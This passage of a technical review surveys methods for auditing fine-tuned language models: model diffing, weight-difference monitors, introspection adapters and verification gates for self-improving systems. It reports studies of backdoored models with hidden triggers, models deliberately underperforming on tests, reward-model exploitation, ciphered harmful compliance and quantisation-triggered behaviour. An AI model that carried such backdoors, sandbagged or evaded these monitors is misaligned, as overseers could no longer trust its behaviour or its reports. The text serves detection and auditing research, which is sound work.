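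In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the same group got better results with a simpler design, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations. It closed 88 per cent of the gap. The autoencoder only has to describe what changed, whereas a crosscoder has to describe everything both models do. Differential verification has the same advantage over subtracting two separate analyses.

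### Narrow fine-tunes

Crosscoders have particular trouble detecting small changes because they learn whatever most reduces their reconstruction error. Learning a concept that both models use all the time reduces that error far more than learning one that a fine-tune has added to a few replies. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) also reports that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

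*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training loss term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Only features outside a reserved shared group may contribute to this prediction. The method also trains on each model's replies to ordinary prompts, because the fine-tune's effects are clearer there than in web text.

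The method was tested on ten models with planted changes, including false beliefs, bad advice and a secret word. In all ten, at least one of the three most exclusive features was related to the planted change, and steering with it altered the model's behaviour. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five.

Kassem and colleagues also steered the reference model. One fine-tune had taught the false belief that bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. The reference model rejected this claim, but agreed with it once they added the feature. The main feature from models trained on harmful advice also made the reference model misbehave. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a direction that the reference model could already use, so a search for entirely new concepts would miss it.

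A method designed to amplify small differences might show differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means equally important in both models, every feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. But identical copies are the easiest case, and the test doesn't show how many misleading features would appear after a harmless fine-tune, which changes the activations without adding anything an auditor needs to know about.

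### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder does not need to subtract one model's weights from the other's, so it can also compare an old model with a replacement that has a different architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into features for model A only, model B only and both, which guarantees that a feature exclusive to one model has no direction in the other. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching tokens.

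A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when its feature was turned up and gave a more truthful answer when the feature was turned down. Over 30 prompts for each feature, steering strongly affected the model the feature came from and hardly affected the other.

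Another test of exclusivity did not rely on the crosscoder. A separately trained linear map translated each direction into the other model's activations, and a judge compared the effects of steering both models. These political features got the top score, meaning that the translated direction did not reproduce the behaviour. This result concerns only how the models represent the concept, so Llama could still describe the Party's positions accurately without having a matching direction.

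Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they were surprised by their third discovery, a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When they turned it up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up.

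Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the random seed. Across three seeds, the Party feature appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and behavioural tests. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that use only part of their network for each token. Its crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variation in the activations, but nobody has yet checked what the features mean.

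### Traces in unrelated text

A dictionary may be unnecessary for narrow fine-tunes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the reference model's activations from the updated model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then averages the differences at each position. Because the texts are unrelated, the effects of their content average out, leaving the shift that the fine-tune applies regardless of the text.

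To interpret this average, they insert it into a prompt for repeating a word and look at which words the model outputs. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". They also use the average to steer the model's output. When the same model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

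To test how useful this is, an agent built on GPT-5 received the results and tried to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It could also send a few prompts to each model before and after fine-tuning. Other agents could use only prompts.

| Agent | Prompts sent to both models | Identified the general subject | Identified many details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
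| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that such test models may be unrealistically easy cases. Every example in a narrow fine-tune concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its training loss by always favouring that subject. In support of this explanation, removing the shift made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, for two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

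Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. One part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data was enough to make a substantial difference, and with equal parts, the agents could no longer identify the subject on average. Two of the three models still kept most of the false beliefs the training was meant to instil, so finding no trace in them would not have shown that they were unchanged. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, also left little or no trace.

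### Singular vectors of the weight difference

Activations depend on the text an auditor chooses, whereas the weight difference does not. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, then a weight difference ΔW changes the output by ΔWa. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how strongly the input matches a pattern v, multiplies the result by a number σ, and adds that much of a direction u to the output. With σ = 3 and a match of 2, for example, it adds 6u. The parts are ordered by σ, largest first. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 parts per matrix, while a full fine-tune can have thousands.

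*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the 20 largest parts of two matrices in each layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. While the model runs, a monitor compares every token's activations with each direction and records the highest and lowest similarity so far. It raises an alarm when a prompt produces a similarity outside that range.

The false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n for t directions and n ordinary prompts from the same population. On any given direction, the latest prompt is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so it sets a new high or low with a probability of about 2/n. Adding this probability over all t directions gives the bound. With 1,280 directions and 256,000 prompts, the rate is at most about 1 per cent. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were below 1 per cent.

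Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93 per cent of the replies to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in ordinary prompts. The monitor had no examples of the triggers in advance, so it can catch attacks that no earlier test covered, but only when somebody uses the trigger.

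To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan run a million conversations through it and ask GPT-5.1 to summarise those that match each direction most and least. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. They confirmed Qwen's preference for emoji on 50 prompts, where it used them in 50 per cent of its replies, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

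As with searches of the outputs, this kind of audit finds no sign of a backdoor if none of the conversations includes its trigger. The audit can also miss subjects that were common in the training data. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of the OLMo fine-tuning examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, but the result would be the same if the audit had overlooked a real change.

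### Reading adapters directly

*From LoRA to Language* (2026) translated adapters' singular directions directly into words, without using conversations. Some of the adapters had been trained to play ALFWorld, a text-based household game. Most of the game's command words ranked first for some direction in some layer, but this happened for every adapter, so the matches didn't show what a particular adapter had learned. With so many layers and directions to search, almost any expected word will turn up somewhere.

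A trained program can do better than a word list, but it first has to handle the fact that the same update can be stored as different numbers. For example, doubling every number in one of an adapter's two thin matrices and halving every number in the other leaves their product unchanged. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular value decomposition to convert each adapter into a standard form, then trains a transformer on the result. It reports strong results at predicting an adapter's attributes and performance. This method sorts adapters into categories the researchers chose in advance, so it would not describe an unexpected change.

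### Training a model to describe its own change

Diff Interpretation Tuning produces a description in ordinary language. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, proceed as follows:

1. They choose a topic, such as basketball, and have a language model write replies that keep referring to it.
2. They train a small adapter that makes the reference model refer to the topic only when a prompt starts with a secret code. They repeat this for 4,760 topics, with a random code each time.
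3. They train one further adapter, the interpreter, on 4,660 of these fine-tunes. At each step they load a fine-tune together with the interpreter, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust only the interpreter's weights towards the correct answer.
4. They load the finished interpreter onto each of the 100 remaining fine-tunes and ask the same question.

A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 4.76 with the interpreter and 1.21 without it. Guesses based on its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The secret code kept the topic out of those replies, so more ordinary questions would hardly have helped. The interpreter did about as well as a tester who knew the code and used it in all 20 questions.

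The interpreter also worked on some kinds of fine-tune that it had not seen in training. When an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, the scores were 4.66 and 4.58, depending on where the character appeared. Higher-rank adapters hardly reduced its performance. When the fine-tune had changed all the weights, the interpreter still did well for Gemma3-4B but clearly worse for Qwen3-4B.

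In another experiment, each model was fine-tuned on 100 news stories written from one headline, and the interpreter had to reconstruct the headline. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. But interpreters did not transfer between tasks. One trained on topics was nearly useless for news stories, with scores of 1.25 and 1.08, and the reverse was also true.

Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to name the secret code, but the interpreters named it in none of 100 cases for any of the five models tested. The researchers tentatively suggest that revealing a behaviour only requires setting it off, while revealing its trigger requires working backwards from the part of the network that detects it. Similarly, someone who reads a program that stores passwords in scrambled form can see what a correct password unlocks, but not what the password is.

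The interpreter changes how the fine-tuned model runs. It never receives the weight difference as input and has no access to the reference model when it generates an answer. It is an open question whether the interpreter responds to the weights or to the activations they produce.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled the method to Llama 3.3 70B and trained on several hundred fine-tunes with much more varied behaviours. They also added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. Larger models gained most from the method. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports on unseen behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 38 per cent for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77 per cent for the one with 14 billion.

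On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a planted behaviour, an investigating agent equipped with the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any one was correct, so the adapter is more useful for narrowing down the possible behaviours than for establishing which one is present.

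In a simulated attack, nine fine-tuned models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, output produced with the adapter led at least once to the correct conclusion that the model would comply with harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. As with the secret codes, the behaviour was easier to recover than its trigger. Another model had learned 52 specific behaviours that exploit the biases of reward models. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated their shared aim of getting high scores from a reward model.

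False reports are common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33 per cent of the replies described deliberate underperformance, against 16 per cent for similar models that don't underperform. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming. Many of the behaviours reported for the unmodified reference model were made up and resembled the training examples.

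Developing the adapter requires creating hundreds of fine-tunes first, but applying it to each later fine-tune of the same reference model takes little effort. It is less sensitive to behaviours that the reference model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two planted behaviours, which were mentioned in 22 and 26 per cent of the model's replies when a fine-tune introduced them after the adapter's training, but in 8 and 10 per cent when the reference model already had them during that training.

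## What does checking only the change leave unproved?

Checking only the change can prove that the updated model is close to the reference model. To conclude that the updated model is safe, a developer also needs evidence that the reference model was safe on the inputs users will send, by a wide enough margin that the difference could not make the updated model unsafe. The check does not provide this evidence. Small permitted differences can also add up to a large one over many updates.

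### The margin argument

A verifier may prove a property of the reference model with a margin m, meaning that on every input in a region, the outputs would have to move by at least m to break the property. If a differential proof shows that the update moves the outputs by less than m on the same region, the updated model has the property too. For example, the aircraft network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. If the reference model's score never exceeds 1,480, the margin is 20. An update that moves the score by at most 5 keeps the property but leaves a guaranteed margin of only 15 for the next update.

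Suppose a proof limits how much an update can change each of a classifier's scores. This guarantees that the top class stays the same only if its lead is at least twice that limit, because its score can fall while another rises. If "dog" leads every other class by at least 3, a limit of 1.4 per score is enough. With a limit of 1.6, the proof fails, although the top class may still stay the same.

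The developer therefore needs to know the size of the margin over the whole region, not just that the property was proved. IVAN's saved proof contains such a number, the lowest bound at any leaf.

### Faults that both versions share

If the reference model has a hidden trigger, a perfectly equivalent update has it too. A differential verifier bounds the difference at zero, regression tests show no lost answers, and model diffing finds no new feature. A comparison reveals less about this kind of fault the more closely the update preserves the old behaviour. Even the introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues, which are applied to a single model rather than used to compare two, reported planted behaviours less often when the reference model already had them.

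Language models are usually tested before an update, not formally verified. If testers found no harmful replies in 10,000 samples from the original model, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of harmful replies is at most about 3 in 10,000. The same bound applies to an exactly equivalent update, but it doesn't prove that harmful replies never occur.

### Inputs outside the region

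A model can also start to cause harm without any change to its weights. Suppose developers examined the model on prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, and the product later accepts up to 100,000. The weight difference is zero, but nobody has examined the model on the longer prompts. Similarly, a tendency to write destructive commands may do little damage until someone connects the model to a program that runs them.

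*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes how a model's harness, the software around it, determines whether the model's abilities turn into reliable work on long tasks. The harness includes tools, context management and control loops. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) kept the base models frozen and added search, self-repair and similar mechanisms. Out of 52 programming tasks, the number solved rose from 24 to 28 for one model and from 29 to 34 for another. A comparison of the base models' weights would have shown no change. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that lasting changes around a fixed model need continual validation, because both the inputs and the evaluators drift.

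Populations drift as well. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that a properly trained diagnostic model can become worse if a biomarker loses its predictive value. Drift can also change which of two versions is better, so an approval that looks bad one month may look good the next. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), standard methods for limiting errors over many approvals work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

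### A small difference in the wrong quantity

The proof must also limit the quantity that the claim is about. Suppose the reference model never uses a certain offensive word, and an update gives that word a probability of 1 per cent at every token. No next-token probability has moved by more than 0.01, but the chance that a 500-token reply avoids the word is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. A limit on next-token probabilities therefore supports claims about single tokens, but claims about whole replies or an agent's actions need their own limits.

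### A hundred small updates

Suppose a developer makes 100 updates, and each version's outputs lie within 0.01 of the previous version's. All that follows about the first and last versions is that they differ by at most

100 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the outputs are probabilities, this limit rules nothing out, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The guarantee that the top class stays the same is lost even sooner. Each update may reduce that class's lead by 0.02, so a lead of 0.6 in the first version could be gone after 30 updates. The real drift may be much smaller. Independent random changes of 0.01 would typically add up to about 0.1, because many would cancel. But training pushes updates in chosen directions, so the developer cannot count on the changes cancelling.

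Comparing every version with one fixed reference prevents small differences from adding up across updates. If every version's outputs must stay within 0.05 of the original's, the hundredth version's do too. This also limits how much the model can improve, so at some point the developer has to verify a newer version in full and make it the reference.

Drug regulators call the problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last, treatments can get worse step by step. Feng and colleagues simulated this for diagnostic software, using sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and improved at least one. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating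 which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty would lower both by 12.5 points.

The policy that compared each proposal with the last approved version let both measures decline. Policies that compared each proposal with all previously approved versions prevented this. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Nearly all of them were acceptable next to the original, so comparing only with the original let through declines that gave up earlier gains. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance in this simulation, because the policies that compared with all approved versions also applied stricter tests.

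### When each check can be wrong

If the checks are statistical, the chance of wrongly approving at least one harmful update grows with the number of such updates. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful update, and the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one of 100 is 63 per cent. Limiting each check's chance of error to 0.05 per cent keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

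This requires knowing the number of updates in advance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, remove this requirement by shrinking the allowance with every test. One of their schedules gives test k an error probability of

δ / (k × (k + 1))

where δ is the limit for the model's whole lifetime. With δ = 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the tenth 0.045 per cent and the hundredth 0.0005 per cent. However many tests follow, the sum never exceeds δ.

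Wu and colleagues used this schedule to train an image classifier. The first proposed update gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws from a confirmation set, so they adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points during development but lost 0.02 on fresh draws, so they kept the existing model.

Under an error budget, later tests miss more real improvements. In a simulation of one modest improvement, a test with at most 512 samples had 29 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level but only 5 per cent at the level allowed for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also warn that an error budget cannot correct for a wrong objective or contaminated test data. It also does not cover a change in the inputs unless the developer can justify the sampling again.

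### An impossibility argument for self-improving systems

A sound proof has no error probability, so a hundred sound proofs are as reliable as one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, builds an impossibility argument on the contrast between such proofs and checks that can err. In the argument, a system keeps proposing changes to its own weights, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let TPRₙ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that total risk stays bounded, and the TPRₙ to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

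A classifier gate calculates some features of the proposed weights and guesses from them whether the change is safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that no set of feature values occurs only for safe changes. Under a further technical condition, every such gate obeys

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ

for a constant C and an exponent β below 1. If the developer makes δₙ shrink like 1/n², for instance, TPRₙ must shrink too, and its sum is finite.

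The limit is also severe over finite periods. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. Suppose also that the δₙ are equal and are allowed to add up to 1 over a million proposals, so each is one in a million. Even the best classifier then accepts only about 0.0087 per cent of safe changes, or about 87 if all million proposals are safe.

Scrivens's alternative is a bounded-update gate, which applies the margin argument to the weights. If the verified model has a margin m, and moving the weights by a distance d moves the behaviour by at most L × d, then every model within the radius

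r = m / L

is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tried this on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. With m = 0.326 and a cautious estimate of L = 44.6, the radius was 0.0073. All 200 random changes within it were safe. Checking the distance took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for simulating the robot. The guarantee covers only the 100 combinations of start and target on which Scrivens measured the margin.

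### What the argument does and does not separate

A gate can calculate an update's distance from the verified model using the weights, and a classifier can use that distance as a feature. Every change smaller than the radius r is safe, so the overlap assumption fails for this feature. The theorem therefore does not really separate classifiers from proofs. The useful distinction is whether the developer knows a region of weights that contains no unsafe model. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may succeed if the developer restricts updates to such a region beforehand.

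The bounded-update gate also had an easier task in the experiments. It accepted no changes of the size used to test the classifiers, and accepted all 500 proposals only when they were about 30 times smaller. The theoretical comparison, 87 accepted changes against 500,000, also assumes changes small enough for the gate to accept half of them. The number of accepted changes doesn't measure how much each one achieves, which may be little.

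Another assumption is that the information available about each change stays limited, but a tester can often collect more data when the required error probability falls. Wu and colleagues prove the narrower result that improvement stops if every fresh test can provide only a bounded amount of evidence. They note that controlling lifetime error does not by itself stop improvement. Scrivens's infinite-horizon theorem also does not cover some schedules on which δₙ shrinks very slowly, although the finite limit still applies to them.

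To go beyond one radius, the system must verify a new model and draw a new region around it, which Scrivens calls ball chaining. Over ten such steps, the robot controller improved by about 10 per cent, but in one run its margin shrank from 0.36 to 0.05. On a simulated arm with obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 in one of five runs. The gate used an estimate of L in that test, and its proof is unsound if the estimate is too low.

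### How far the transformer bound reaches

For transformers, Scrivens derives a formula for L when an update changes only LoRA adapters. The derivation multiplies each layer's contribution by the amplification factors of the later layers, but the final formula omits these factors and just adds the contributions. The published radii for four model sizes match this sum. For GPT-2, the radius allows 3.5 training steps. If each later layer amplified a change by a factor of 1.5, roughly the average that Andric measured for an edit to TinyLlama, the radius would allow less than a fifth of a step.

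In the experiments on language models, Scrivens estimated L from sampled changes rather than using the formula, and multiplied the estimate by five for safety. For GPT-2, "safe" meant that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the radius passed. But a model can predict text well and still help with dangerous requests, so a limit on perplexity is the wrong test for most safety claims.

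In a larger experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. Whenever training moved the model outside the current radius, Scrivens ran a safety check and, if the model passed, drew a new region around it. When the check used ten prompts, the model passed all 42 times. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model was unsafe, with a score of 0.98. The model therefore passed every check in the first run because ten prompts covered too little.

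The radius was also too large. Scrivens calculated it from a margin of 1.0, as if the score could fall to zero before the model became unsafe. If 0.98 already counts as unsafe, the margin is at most 0.02, and the radius should be at least 50 times smaller.

### Learning without changing the certified file

One proposal keeps the released file identical while the model learns. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, start from a model quantised to 4 bits, in which each weight is one of 16 codes times a shared scale. Many values round to the same code. If the neighbouring values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, everything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell, and train the model only inside it:

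new weight = stored value + room × tanh(trained number)

A weight's room is the distance from its stored value to the nearer end of its cell, minus a small safety margin. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight out of its cell. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly.

Liu and colleagues prove that rounding the updated weights gives back the original codes if the scales stay fixed and the storage format is precise enough. The codes matched in every test except two long sequences of updates, and in each of those, one weight out of 1.4 billion rounded to a different code.

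The claims about learning rest on measurements rather than proof. On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the updated models recalled 83 to 99 per cent of a set of new facts. After five further updates, one model retained 19 per cent of what it had first learned, or 85 per cent if training also repeated material from earlier updates. Each update leaves less room for later ones, and restoring that room requires a new quantised file. Liu and colleagues leave open whether this cycle can continue indefinitely.

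Unchanged codes do not prove unchanged behaviour, because users receive answers from the updated weights, not the rounded ones. In one sequence of updates, the first lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 8.2 points while every code stayed the same. In another test, Liu and colleagues forced the weights from a failed training run back into the cells. The resulting model passed the code check but had a perplexity of about 2 million, which made it useless as a language model. Attackers have exploited the same gap to make models that behave differently before and after quantisation. Liu and colleagues state that a certificate of behaviour does not transfer to the updated model, and that auditors must run the behavioural tests again.

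### Why compare with an imperfect reference?

No verifier can prove a broad safety property of a large language model. A developer who rejects a comparison because the reference model was never proved safe still can't prove the updated model safe. The realistic alternative is to test the model again, which may miss the same faults.

A comparison also needs no full definition of correct behaviour, because the reference model takes its place. Teuber and colleagues describe equivalence properties as comparatively easy to formalise. Such a property covers even behaviour that nobody thought to list. If a model has served users for a year without a serious incident, that record, which no test set reproduces, can provide some evidence that a close update will also be safe.

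The developer still has to specify the region, the measure of difference, its limit and any intended changes. Feng and colleagues had to choose two measures and a tolerance before they could define an acceptable update. The comparison then supports a relative claim, such as "no more than 5 points worse than the approved version". The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 proposal for medical software uses relative checks in this limited role. The regulator reviews the original product, the kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make and the procedure for approving them. Later versions within those limits can then go into use without another full review.
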